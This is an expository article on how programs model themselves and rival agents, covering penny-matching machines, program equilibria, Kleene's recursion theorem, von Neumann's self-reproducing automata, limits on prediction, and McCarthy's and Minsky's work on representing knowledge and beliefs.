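# How AI systems model themselves and rival agents

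## What it means for a program to model itself, its situation or a rival

Many computer programs have to act on facts about themselves and other agents. A robot has to allow for how far its arm can reach, a trading program profits from correctly guessing what competing programs will bid, and a chatbot gets questions about what it is and what it can do. Researchers in mathematical logic, artificial intelligence, game theory and robotics study how programs can hold and use such facts. Their work goes back to proofs from the 1930s about formulas and machines that refer to themselves.

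The difficulty grows when the other agent is also a program, because each may model the other, including the other's model of it. One question is what a representation must be able to express before a program can reason about these nested models. Another is how an observer can tell whether a program is consulting a model of itself or a rival, since it may produce correct sentences about either without doing so.

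### Two games

Much of the theory uses two small games. In the first, matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails and reveal their choices at the same time. The matcher takes a point from the other player if the coins match, and the mismatcher takes one if they differ. Each cell in the payoff table gives the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
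|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects, and the interests of the two conflict only in part.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The exact numbers matter less than their order. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) require only that a player gets the most points for defecting against a cooperator, fewer for mutual cooperation, fewer still for mutual defection, and the fewest for cooperating against a defector. With the numbers above, whenever a player switches to defection, that player gains one point and the other loses two.

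A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may be a single action or a rule for choosing among actions at random.

The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in single actions, because whoever loses a round would have done better by showing the other face, but it does have one in which both players choose at random. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The matcher is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires q to be one half. The same calculation for the mismatcher also gives one half, so in equilibrium each player tosses a fair coin.

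In matching pennies, a program that tosses a fair coin needs no model of its opponent. It breaks even on average against every opponent, even a very bad one. Against a mismatcher that shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a matcher that always shows heads would gain an average of 0.2 points a round, but the mismatcher can learn that pattern. Modelling a rival improves a program's score only when the rival departs from equilibrium, and a program that acts on its model usually departs from equilibrium too.

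### Model, self-model, situation and rival

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two engineers at Bell Laboratories, each built a relay machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. In a 1953 memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method of play than to John von Neumann's. A character in Poe's "The Purloined Letter" wins by reading his opponent, whereas von Neumann, a founder of game theory, analysed the game in terms of equilibrium.

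*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs both designs in software. Each machine classifies each point in a game into one of eight states by whether a player won the play before last, whether it then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it won the last play. Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, uses its own wins and choices. For each state it keeps a counter between −3 and +3, which goes up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. Shannon's machine uses the opponent's wins and choices. If the opponent did the same thing the last two times a state came up, the machine predicts that it will do so again; otherwise it plays at random.

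*Matter, Mind and Models* (Minsky, 1965) defines a *model* as something an observer can use to answer questions about something else. SEER's counters can be used to predict what its opponent will do next, so they are a model of the opponent, even though their labels refer only to SEER's own wins and changes. The labels matter less than it might seem, because the eight states carry the same information from either player's side. For example, if SEER won both of the last two plays, the coins agreed both times, so the opponent changed its choice exactly when SEER did. Similar reasoning covers the other cases.

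For each of its eight states, SEER also uses two bits to record whether it won both, one or neither of its last two plays there. After two wins it follows the counter, after one win it follows the counter with odds of three to one, and after none it plays at random. The record tracks how well SEER's own play has been doing and sets how far SEER relies on its predictions. That makes it a small *self-model*, meaning a model of a system's own body, program, knowledge or behaviour that the system itself has and uses.

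A system's *situation* is the set of facts about where it is, what it is, who else is present and what it can do. For a penny-matching program, these include whether it is the matcher, how many rounds remain and whether it faces a person or a machine. Neither Bell machine could store such facts. The engineers eventually built an umpire machine that connected the two, which then played each other for several thousand games. Neither machine's memory could record that its opponent was now a machine instead of a person.

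When the machines were connected in this way, each had a *rival*, meaning another agent whose goals conflict at least partly with the system's own and which may model the system in turn. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. In the ten software games that Breazu and colleagues ran, SEER led in three after 50 plays and in none after 200, when it trailed by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. The machine with the self-model therefore lost, but this is weak evidence about the worth of self-models in general, because the two designs also differ in other ways. Hagelbarger credited the small machine's "agility", which is plausible because a SEER counter at +3 needs four contrary plays before it points the other way, while Shannon's machine revises its bet after two.

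### Having code, predicting behaviour, describing oneself

Saying that a program "knows itself" can mean that it has access to its own code, that it can predict its own behaviour, or that it can describe itself in words. A program can have one of these abilities without the others.

Access to code is the easiest to arrange, because a programmer can give a program its own text as input. Where that is not allowed, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points to quines, which are programs that reproduce their own source code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any computable procedure can obtain its own text this way. The web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front that faces a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. The robot then has a complete low-level description of itself, which it uses in whatever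 way its builder programmed.

A program can make only slight use of its model of a rival. CliqueBot, a standard example in this literature, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies therefore cooperate, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, but one extra space in the opponent's code makes CliqueBot defect. It compares the two programs character by character without predicting what either will do.

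Even someone who tries to predict a program's behaviour from its code may fail. Shannon's 1953 survey, *Computers and Automata*, describes Alan Turing's result that no machine can always determine, from another machine's description, whether that machine will go on printing its answer for ever. Many programs are easy to predict, but even experts can mispredict some short ones. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed audiences the full code of a program that defects unless it finds a proof, within a fixed length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. They asked what the program does against a copy of itself. Roughly 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science had about five minutes to discuss the question in small groups, and around 95 per cent guessed that it defects. In fact, it cooperates if the length limit is large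 enough. This was an informal poll at talks, not a controlled experiment.

Programs can often predict behavior without access to the code that produces it. SEER had no access to its own wiring diagram, but its record of recent wins served as a rough forecast of how well its rule would do in each state. A program that logs its own moves could also learn that it tends to switch after two losses, and an opponent with the same log could learn just as much.

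A program's statements about itself need not match its behavior or come from a self-model. A programmer can write a program that always shows heads but prints "I choose at random" when asked. SEER has a working self-model but no means of reporting it. Minsky argued that even when a system has both, its answer to a general question about its own nature describes its model of itself, and the strength of its conviction is evidence only about that model. If the model is wrong, a sincere and fluent answer will also be wrong. Language models learn from text in which people have already described such systems, so a correct statement may come from that text rather than from a self-model.

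### When each program simulates the other

Suppose two programs play one round of matching pennies, and each has the other's source code. The matcher's rule is to run the mismatcher and show the same face it shows. The mismatcher's rule is to run the matcher and show the opposite face.

The matcher needs the mismatcher's choice before it can make its own, so it runs a copy of the mismatcher. That copy needs the matcher's choice, so it runs a copy of the matcher, which runs another copy of the mismatcher. Each copy waits for the next one and there is no last copy, so none of them ever returns an answer. A faster computer would only run out of memory sooner. The problem doesn't depend on the payoffs either. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the same infinite regress between two players who simulate each other in that game.

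A program cannot protect itself by first checking whether its rival will halt, because Turing proved that no such check works in every case. Theorists often allow only programs that are sure to halt, or treat a failure to halt as a default action such as defection. These rules make the game well defined, but they leave open how a program should reach a decision. Three approaches to that problem recur in the literature.

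One way to make such programs halt is to limit the depth of simulation. A matcher at depth 0 shows heads without simulating anything. A mismatcher at depth 1 simulates that matcher and shows tails, a matcher at depth 2 simulates that mismatcher and shows tails, a mismatcher at depth 3 shows heads, and a matcher at depth 4 shows heads. Each program that simulates beats the rival exactly one level below it. Greater depth doesn't guarantee a win, since the matcher at depth 4 shows heads and loses to the mismatcher at depth 1, which shows tails. In practice, a program has to estimate how deep its rival goes. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019) applies this approach to human players, using a theory that sorts people by how many steps of such reasoning they take and a statistical method that updates the program's model during play.

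The cut-off can also be random. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, discuss a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates at once with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, some program in the chain of simulations eventually cooperates at once, and those above it copy that move. With ε at 0.05, the chain is 19 simulations long on average. With three players, each program that does not cooperate at once simulates two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below one half, the simulations can multiply without end.

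A program can also avoid the regress by reasoning about its rival's program without running it. For example, anyone who reads a program consisting only of the line "show heads" knows what it will do. More generally, a program can search for a proof about its rival's output, as the program in the poll by Critch and colleagues does. Löb's theorem, a result about statements that concern their own provability, shows that there is a finite proof that two copies of this program cooperate. Most of the audience had expected no such proof to exist, because a proof that one copy cooperates would have to contain a proof that the other does, and so on forever. Cooper and colleagues point out that, in practice, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a rival's output if the rival is a large neural network.

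The remaining option is to look for a fixed point, a pair of choices in which each is what its program would do given the other. This replaces simulation with a pair of equations. In matching pennies, the matcher's choice must equal the mismatcher's, and the mismatcher's must be the opposite of the matcher's, so no pair of definite choices is a fixed point. The equations do have a solution if the players choose with probabilities. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, then p = q and q = 1 − p, so both are one half, which is also the equilibrium of the game. Two players who copy each other in the prisoner's dilemma have two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues object to the method because a program facing several fixed points, or none, still lacks a procedure for choosing what to do.

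### What the language has to express

All of this assumes that a program can represent the relevant facts, and ordinary data structures are poor at representing some of them. A program can easily store a rival's telephone number in a table by putting the digits next to the rival's name. But it can't record that the rival knows the program's number just by putting digits in another cell.

If a program shares a telephone line with a bakery, the two have the same number. A rival that dials the program's number also dials the bakery's, and either description can replace the other because dialling depends only on the digits. But the rival may know the program's number without knowing the bakery's, because it has never learned that they share a line. What the rival knows therefore can't be just the string of digits. The program needs to represent the number under a description, as "the program's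 number" rather than "the bakery's number". It may also need to record that the rival knows the combination to the rival's own safe, even though the program has no digits to store.

A programmer could represent a single foreseen fact by adding a switch labelled "rival knows my phone number" and setting it to true. But the label means something only to the programmer, so the program cannot infer from the switch that the rival can call unless someone writes that rule by hand. Each further fact, such as the rival knowing that the program knows this, would need its own switch, and the list of such facts is endless.

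The same limit applies in matching pennies. SEER's counters can record that an opponent tends to repeat its choice after a win, but not that the opponent has noticed SEER's habits or has already chosen its next coin before SEER guesses. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, held that an intelligent program needs an overall picture of its world and must use it to interpret each new input. They called a language epistemologically adequate if it can express the information that an agent can actually get. By that standard, SEER's eight counters are inadequate against a rival that learns, because an agent can find out that its rival has noticed its habits and the counters cannot record this.

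## Whether a machine can contain a full description of itself, 1938 to 1968

In *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness*, John Case sets out the old objection that no machine can contain a complete model of itself. According to this objection, a complete model would have to include the fact that the machine has a self-model, so it would contain a model of the model, a model of that, and so on without end, and no finite machine would have room for them all.

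For program text, the objection is partly right. A program 1,000 characters long cannot contain its own text as a quotation, because the text and its two quotation marks would already take up 1,002 characters. But a program can store something shorter and rebuild its text from that. Here is a three-line example in Python, adapted from *What is 2018 Recursion Theorem* (2018):

```
lines = ['print("lines =", lines)', 'for line in lines: print(line)']
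print("lines =", lines)
for line in lines: print(line)
```

The first line stores copies of the second and third lines as a list of two pieces of text. The second line prints "lines =" and then the whole list, with its brackets and quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. The third line prints the two pieces without their quotation marks, which reproduces the second and third lines. The program therefore prints its full text without storing a copy of its first line.

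This program only prints its text. A longer one could keep the same characters in memory and then count them, search them or compare them with a rival's code.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Kleene proved that a program can perform any computation on its own text. According to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010), the theorem and its proof take up two lines of a short 1938 paper on naming infinite ordinal numbers.

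Let f(x, y) be any computable function of a program text x and an input y. It stands for whatever someone wants a program to do with its own text. The theorem guarantees that some program e computes f(e, y) on every input y. If the computation of f(e, y) never finishes for some y, e never finishes on that input either.

The proof uses two facts about programming languages. Every computable function has a program, and a program's first input can be fixed mechanically. Given the text t of a program with two inputs, and a value v, we can write S(t, v), a program that runs t with v as its first input, by adding a line at the top of t that sets that input to v. The proof then takes three steps.

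1. Define g(t, y) = f(S(t, t), y). To compute g, write out the program that runs t on t's own text, then apply f to that program's text and y. All of this is computable, so some program d computes g.
2. Let e = S(d, d), the program that runs d on d's own text.
3. On input y, program e computes g(d, y). By the definition of g, this is f(S(d, d), y), which is f(e, y).

Program e contains the text of d, which is shorter than the text of e. When e runs, it computes S(d, d), which is the text of e. The text of d therefore has the same role as the list in the Python program. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he just "fiddled around" with the second fact.

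The theorem holds in every programming language that meets a short list of conditions. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that these languages include Turing machines, which have no built-in way for a procedure to call itself. A program with access to its own text can still call itself by running that text. For example, it can compute the factorial of 5 by running its text on 4, that copy runs it on 3, and so on until the process stops at 0.

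A program also needs little computing time to access its own text. Case cites a result that, in any natural programming language, e takes time proportional to the length of the program for f plus that program's running time. He also describes a program that outputs 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise, the comparison CliqueBot makes before deciding whether to cooperate.

Case also describes a game meant to show that self-knowledge can help a player win. One player names a computable function H, which may grow very fast. The other must write a program that accepts a finite set of more than H(n) numbers, where n is the program's own length in bits. A program with access to its own text can measure n, compute H(n) and accept every number from 0 to H(n), which is H(n) + 1 numbers. Self-knowledge makes the program simpler but isn't needed to win. The second player can instead pick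 a number N larger than the program's length and have the program accept every number up to the largest of H(0), H(1), ..., H(N). This works because writing N down takes far fewer than N bits.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann took up a similar problem for machines made of physical parts. The lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began by observing that living things produce others like themselves and, through evolution, have produced more complicated ones. This seemed to conflict with his second observation, that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, apparently because it needs a full description of the product as well as rules for building it.

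Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as switches, girders and muscle-like parts that contract on a signal. A machine could in principle inspect an object and copy it directly, but that is awkward when the parts connect in every direction. He preferred to have the machine work from a coded description on a tape, which is itself a chain of parts. If X is any machine, φ(X) is the tape that describes it. His design has three units:

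- A, the constructor, builds X when it is given φ(X), and uses up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, turns one tape into two identical tapes without decoding them.
- C, the control, first has B copy the tape and then has A build X from one of the copies. Finally it attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

The machine reproduces when its tape is φ(A + B + C). B makes two copies of the tape, A uses one to build a new A + B + C, and C attaches the other to the new machine. This leaves the parent without a tape unless B makes three copies.

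The tape describes A, B and C but not itself. The constructor reads it as instructions and the copier duplicates it as a row of parts, so the new machine gets a tape even though no tape describes a tape. *From Idea to Reality* credits this double use with avoiding the infinite regress of a tape that describes itself. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a version that uses its tape in the same two ways on a grid of cells, the setting of von Neumann's later work. Von Neumann also answered the suspicion that the argument is circular by explaining that he had defined all three units to work for any X before choosing an X that includes them.

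He also considered random damage. Suppose the tape describes a fourth unit, D, which plays no part in reproduction. If one element of that description changes, the machine builds an offspring with an altered D and passes on the altered tape. The parent still has its original D, so its tape no longer describes it correctly, but no part of the machine checks the tape against D. A machine can therefore act on a description of itself that is wrong.

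*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies Kleene's and von Neumann's results to language models. It finds evidence only that the models have "quasi-introspection", without complete access to a description of themselves.

### The robot and the mirror

Case uses the mirror robot from his web page *Machine Self-Reference* to illustrate Kleene's theorem. The robot copies its program onto the board, correcting for the mirror's reversal of left and right. The board may also hold other data, such as a sum to work out. The robot corresponds to e, the use its builder chose for the copy to f, and the other data to y.

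The robot makes its copy outside its own body, so it never needs to contain one. The regress would return if the copy also had to show the board, because the board would then need a picture of itself. The robot gets a complete description of its program, but not of what is happening in the robot and on the board at that moment. Minsky similarly held that a machine trying to analyse each of its steps as it took them would never get past the first, but that with enough memory it could examine a recorded earlier state in full detail.

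Case calls the copy on the board a low-level self-model. A higher-level self-model consists of general statements about behaviour, and his example for a machine is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function." He notes that a machine with a strong enough mathematical theory may be able to prove such a statement from its low-level description. It cannot always do this, because there are limits on what any program can work out from program text.

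### Why no program can predict every program

A universal predictor would be a program P that takes the text of any program that shows heads or tails and correctly outputs which face it will show. By the recursion theorem, for any proposed P, someone can write a mismatcher, a program that obtains its own text, runs P on it and shows the opposite of P's output. P is therefore wrong about the mismatcher unless it runs forever and makes no prediction.

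The proof rules out a single program that correctly predicts all others, including those that consult it and do the opposite. A second predictor can still predict the mismatcher that runs P correctly every time, by running P and reversing the answer, though it will fail against a mismatcher that runs the second predictor. A program can also predict itself correctly, for example by printing "heads" and then showing heads.

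The same construction shows that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. This is Turing's result on the halting problem, which Shannon described. A program can run a supposed halting checker on its own text, then loop forever if the checker outputs "halts" and stop if it outputs "runs forever". A working checker would also make a universal predictor possible, because the predictor could use it to find out which programs halt and then run only those.

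*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* uses the recursion theorem to prove a more general result, Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. A program can run any supposed test for such a property on itself. If the test finds the property, the program then behaves like one that lacks it, and otherwise it behaves like one that has it. The test is therefore wrong about that program, so no program can tell from the code of every possible rival whether that rival ever defects. CliqueBot avoids the problem because it only compares texts. Logicians have found related limits on what a system can prove or know about itself, including Löb's theorem and the paradoxes of knowledge.

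Two arguments about physical systems from the same period had similar conclusions. Karl Popper, in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), argued that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future states, even if classical physics fixed them in advance. One of his reasons was that the machine would need complete, current information about itself, and taking in that information would change its state.

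Donald MacKay, in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), imagined an observer who predicts a woman's choice from a complete description of her brain. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would no longer match the description it was based on. The observer could allow for this by looking for a prediction that would be accurate if she believed it, but MacKay argued that she would not be mistaken to reject it, because her rejection would make it inaccurate. An observer who did not tell her the prediction could still be right about her choice.

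Neither argument needs an agent that tries to do the opposite of what someone predicts, so in that respect both apply more widely than the proof about programs. But both concern complete physical states, and less detailed forecasts often come true even when the person they describe believes them. For example, someone who hears that she will eat breakfast tomorrow may well eat it.

### Minsky's models of models

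Minsky worked on "Matter, Mind and Models" from about 1954, published it in 1965 and reprinted it in a 1968 collection. His definition of a model includes the observer as well as the model and the thing modelled, and he argued that leaving out the observer's purposes leads to circular definitions. For example, von Neumann's tape is a good model for an engineer who wants to count the machine's switches, but it is useless to someone who cannot decode it or who wants to know where the machine will float next.

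Minsky used M for a person or machine and W for the world, and added a star for each level of modelling. Because M is part of the world, M's model of the world can include a model of M, which can include a model of M's model of the world. The right-hand column below applies his notation to a program that plays matching pennies.

| Symbol | What it is | What it could hold in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
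| W* | M's model of the world | The rules and the opponent's habits |
| M* | The model of M within W* | The program's own habits |
| W** | The model of W* within M* | How reliable its predictions of the opponent are |
| M** | The model of M* within W** | How accurate its record of its own habits is |

Minsky wrote that a man uses M* to answer how tall he is, but can only use M** to answer what kind of thing he is. Minsky thought that M* has two loosely separated parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals and social life. On this account, someone who says he has both a mind and a body is describing the rough structure of M*.

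He explained belief in free will in a similar way. People looking at their own minds find rules in some areas and none in others. They dislike the idea that either rules or chance controls them, so they add a third part, the will, about which they can say nothing definite. Whenever they notice a regularity in the will, they move it to the part governed by rules.

Minsky predicted that intelligent machines would be as confused and stubborn as people in their convictions about mind and matter, consciousness, and free will. The prediction is hard to test on language models because they could be repeating these convictions from the human writing they learn from.

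He saw no paradox in the stack of models. Each inner model can be simpler than the one around it, and the innermost can be empty. Even a complete self-model is possible, since a Turing machine can print its entire description and still carry out any other computation. Such a machine can also contain an interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their descriptions. By running its own description, the machine can calculate what it would do in a hypothetical circumstance. The simulated copy can do the same, to as many levels as memory allows. But if each copy has to simulate itself in exactly the same circumstance before acting, the process never ends, as with the two penny-matching programs that simulate each other.

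The interpreter also made Minsky's term "contained in" ambiguous. W** contains W* in the sense that it has to run W* as a subroutine, but W* contains W** in the more ordinary sense that W** is a part of it. Minsky concluded that the term was too crude for the relations between parts of programs, and that his notion of a model was too crude to support a technical theory. He could not say how a machine would decide whether to use W* or W** to answer a question. He wrote that an adequate analysis would need much more advanced ideas for representing information-processing structures in symbols.

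## The argument that existing languages were inadequate, and reflective languages, 1958 to 2004

John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, had made a similar complaint before Minsky published his. At a conference in 1958 he argued that a machine can probably discover an abstract idea only if it can represent that idea fairly simply. His example in the published paper, *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position and remembered past games to avoid repeating a loss. McCarthy held that no existing or proposed method would let the program discover the opposition, a general principle about which player will have to give way in an endgame. No setting of the program's weights could represent this principle.

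McCarthy concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. His proposed program, the advice taker, would accept facts and goals as sentences in a formal language and deduce what to do. In his main example, someone is at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program is given sentences such as `at(I, desk)`, `at(car, home)` and `want(at(I, airport))`, along with rules about when a person can walk or drive. From 16 premises it deduces `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, and this conclusion makes it act.

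People normally instruct machines with a sequence of commands, whose effect depends on their order and on the machine's state. McCarthy preferred to instruct the advice taker with statements, because their meaning depends less on order and state. The instructor could add a statement later without knowing how the program worked, and the program could combine it with the statements it already had.

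After the talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. One of his objections concerned the word "at". McCarthy's premises let the program infer that if the desk is at home and home is in the county, then the desk is in the county. But a person at a desk is only close to it, and if closeness worked the same way, a chain of neighbouring places would make everything close to everything else. A programmer could fix this by using two relations instead of one, but the objection shows how easily a program can draw false conclusions from a badly chosen vocabulary, even when its rules of deduction are sound.

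### True descriptions that an agent cannot use

McCarthy and Hayes developed the argument in 1969 by separating the truth of a description from its usefulness to an agent. They called a representation metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. For example, physicists can represent a gas as a huge number of moving particles and derive general laws from that. But nobody measures the position and speed of every particle in a sample of gas. People know its pressure and temperature instead, so the particle description is metaphysically adequate but not epistemologically adequate. McCarthy and Hayes also tentatively proposed a third standard, heuristic adequacy, for a language that can express the reasoning a program uses to solve a problem.

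McCarthy and Hayes applied the same distinction to descriptions of people and machines. An automaton is a device whose next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. They represented the world as a system of connected automata, with perhaps one for each person in a room, and used this to define what it means for someone to be able to do something. But they found it useless for recording facts about a particular person. They estimated that representing someone's knowledge might take 2 to the power of 10 billion states, as many as a computer memory of about 1.25 gigabytes can have. More seriously, nobody knows another person well enough to say which of those states that person is in.

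Suppose a penny-matching program learns that its rival has noticed its habit of showing heads. In terms of states, this means that the rival is in one of an enormous number of states. The program can't list these states, and it can describe them only as the ones in which the rival has noticed the habit. It therefore needs a language that can directly express the fact that the rival has noticed.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a formal language for common-sense facts about causes, abilities and knowledge. People tell each other such facts in ordinary English, though McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that English is poor at expressing what people know about how to recognize a face. The reasoning program they had in mind would also use the formal language to express its goals and its assessment of its own progress. They left open whether the language would need special operators for knowledge, like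 those in the modal logics that philosophers were developing.

### What a general-purpose language leaves out

Any general-purpose programming language can already compute whatever a computer can compute, so one could object that a new language adds nothing. McCarthy had accepted the first point in 1958. He listed five features that a system would need to develop human-level intelligence, and the first was that it could represent every possible behaviour, which any general-purpose language allows. The second was that interesting changes in behaviour must be expressible in a simple way, and he said his work concentrated mainly on this one.

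McCarthy gave two reasons why the first feature is not enough. Interesting programs are extremely rare among all possible programs, so a machine that tries programs at random will hardly ever find one. And a small change in an abstract idea usually doesn't correspond to a small change in the code. He compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints, where a random change would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet.

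An engineer could rebuild Hagelbarger's machine SEER to allow for an opponent that notices its habits, so the task is computable. But nobody could simply tell the existing SEER that it faces such an opponent. A program with a suitable language and a rule about how opponents exploit habits could use that fact as soon as it was told. The complaint about existing languages concerned what a program can state and use, so Kleene's theorem doesn't answer it. A program that has its own full text still has to work out which general facts about itself follow from that text.

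McCarthy's argument leaves open the possibility that a program could develop useful representations of its own, without anyone designing a language for them. McCarthy and Hayes mentioned simulated natural selection as a way to get an intelligent program without understanding it. They thought this approach had not had much success by then and seemed dangerous, because a program its designer did not understand might get out of control.

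### Mike's telephone number

Ten years later McCarthy worked through a case in which the obvious notation gives a wrong answer. Suppose Mike and Mary have the same telephone number, and Pat knows Mike's number but not that Mary shares it. A programmer might write these facts as follows:

```
knows(pat, telephone(mike))
telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)
```

Ordinary logic lets us replace a term with an equal one, so we can use the second line to rewrite the first as `knows(pat, telephone(mary))`, which means that Pat knows Mary's number. As with the program and the bakery that share a phone line, the replacement is correct for dialling but not for knowing, believing or wanting.

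The philosopher Gottlob Frege had described the problem in 1892. On his account, "Mike's telephone number" stands for the number in a sentence about dialling it, and for the concept of that number in a sentence about knowing it. In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (1979), McCarthy turned this into a notation with separate names for things and for concepts of them, in which the names of concepts begin with a capital letter.

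| Expression | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| `mike` | Mike himself |
| `Mike` | The concept of Mike |
| `telephone(mike)` | The number, such as 333-3333 |
| `Telephone(Mike)` | The concept of Mike's telephone number |
| `Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))` | The proposition that Pat knows Mike's telephone number |

Another function, `denot`, leads from a concept to the thing it is a concept of, so `denot(Telephone(Mike))` is the number itself. The two facts now become:

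```
true Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))
denot(Telephone(Mike)) = denot(Telephone(Mary))
```

The second line equates the numbers that the two concepts refer to, not the concepts themselves, so a program cannot replace `Telephone(Mike)` with `Telephone(Mary)` in the first line, and the false conclusion no longer follows. To reach that conclusion, the program would also need the fact that Pat knows the two numbers are equal, and axioms about how knowledge combines.

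Because propositions are objects too, they can go inside other propositions. McCarthy used `Know` for knowing what something is or whether it is so, and `K` for knowing that it is so:

```
Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)))
K(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)))
```

The proposition that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number differs from the proposition that Joe knows that Pat knows it. The first is useful to a program that has no information about whether Pat knows the number, because the program can still record that Joe could answer the question. With further nesting, the program can record that a rival knows what the program knows about the rival.

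Knowing a phone number is hard to define, since even people who don't know Mike's number know that Mike's number is Mike's number. McCarthy suggested that Pat knows the number if there are some digits that Pat knows it to be, where the digits have a standard concept of their own. *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) describes a robot that stores the fact that Bill has the easiest phone number, without knowing what the easiest number is. A carelessly written rule would count the robot as knowing Bill's number. Schubert's solution is to let the language quote expressions, so that the robot must have the actual string of digits to count as knowing the number.

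McCarthy's repair added new objects and functions but left the rules of logic unchanged. This suggests a narrower complaint, that standard logic lacked the vocabulary to describe knowledge but did not need replacing. Schubert disagrees, at least for a robot that has to explain itself to people. He wants the robot's language to be close to English, with words such as "most", "probably" and "almost", which standard logic does not provide.

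McCarthy also acknowledged that his 1979 paper did not settle what a concept is. For example, he left open whether "not not Q" is the same proposition as Q. If all logically equivalent propositions were the same, anyone who knew one mathematical truth would know them all, and a program using the language would conclude that a rival who knew the rules of a game also knew all their consequences.

### When an observer may ascribe beliefs to a program

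The notation can express that a program believes something, but it gives no way to decide whether the program does. McCarthy took up that question in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He imagined a table listing the sentences a machine believes in each of its states, and he set out criteria for judging the table as a whole. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, be fairly consistent, and change for good reasons, such as new observations. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. Any assertions it makes should be among its beliefs unless it has a reason to lie. An observer should also prefer the table that explains the behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so a stone would be given none.

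By these criteria a thermostat can believe that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, but it has no beliefs about its beliefs. Similarly, when one of SEER's counters stands at +3, we can reasonably say that the machine believes it will win by repeating its choice. Saying that it believes its opponent is predictable would go too far, because the simpler belief explains everything it does.

McCarthy admitted that the criteria were vague but thought they would rarely allow two very different answers. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two solutions are almost never found unless the message is very short. The comparison supports his view less well for simple machines, because they produce the equivalent of very short messages.

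The sentences in the table belong to the observer's language, and McCarthy did not assume that the machine stores them in any form. An observer can therefore correctly ascribe a belief about a rival to a program that has no separate representation of the rival. The criteria are a test of when ascribing beliefs is useful for prediction, not of whether a program is consulting a model.

Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its full code, because the program's current state may be hard to observe and simulating it may be a billion times too slow. McCarthy argued that programs would need to ascribe beliefs for similar reasons. For example, a program that plans trips would have to work out what travel agents and airline computers know.

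McCarthy also considered competition between programs. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on only if two or three are. Computers can be built out of these cells. McCarthy imagined several such computers, or "Life robots", sharing one grid, some cooperating and some competing. Each could know all the rules of its world, and even the grid's starting pattern.

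Even with this complete knowledge, a robot could not foresee what its rivals would do, because its simulation of the world would run more slowly than the world. No cleverer method could always predict events before they happened either, for the same reason that no program can predict every program. McCarthy therefore claimed that a successful robot would need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots and predict their reactions by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals.

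He said he had no idea how to prove this. The argument does show that exact simulation is not generally available to the robots, but a robot might instead rely on statistics about its rivals' habits, as Shannon's machine did. McCarthy suggested four ways a robot could get its theory of other robots. Its designer could build the theory in, or the robot could learn it from experience, derive it from the physics and starting pattern, or discover by experiment how robots are made.

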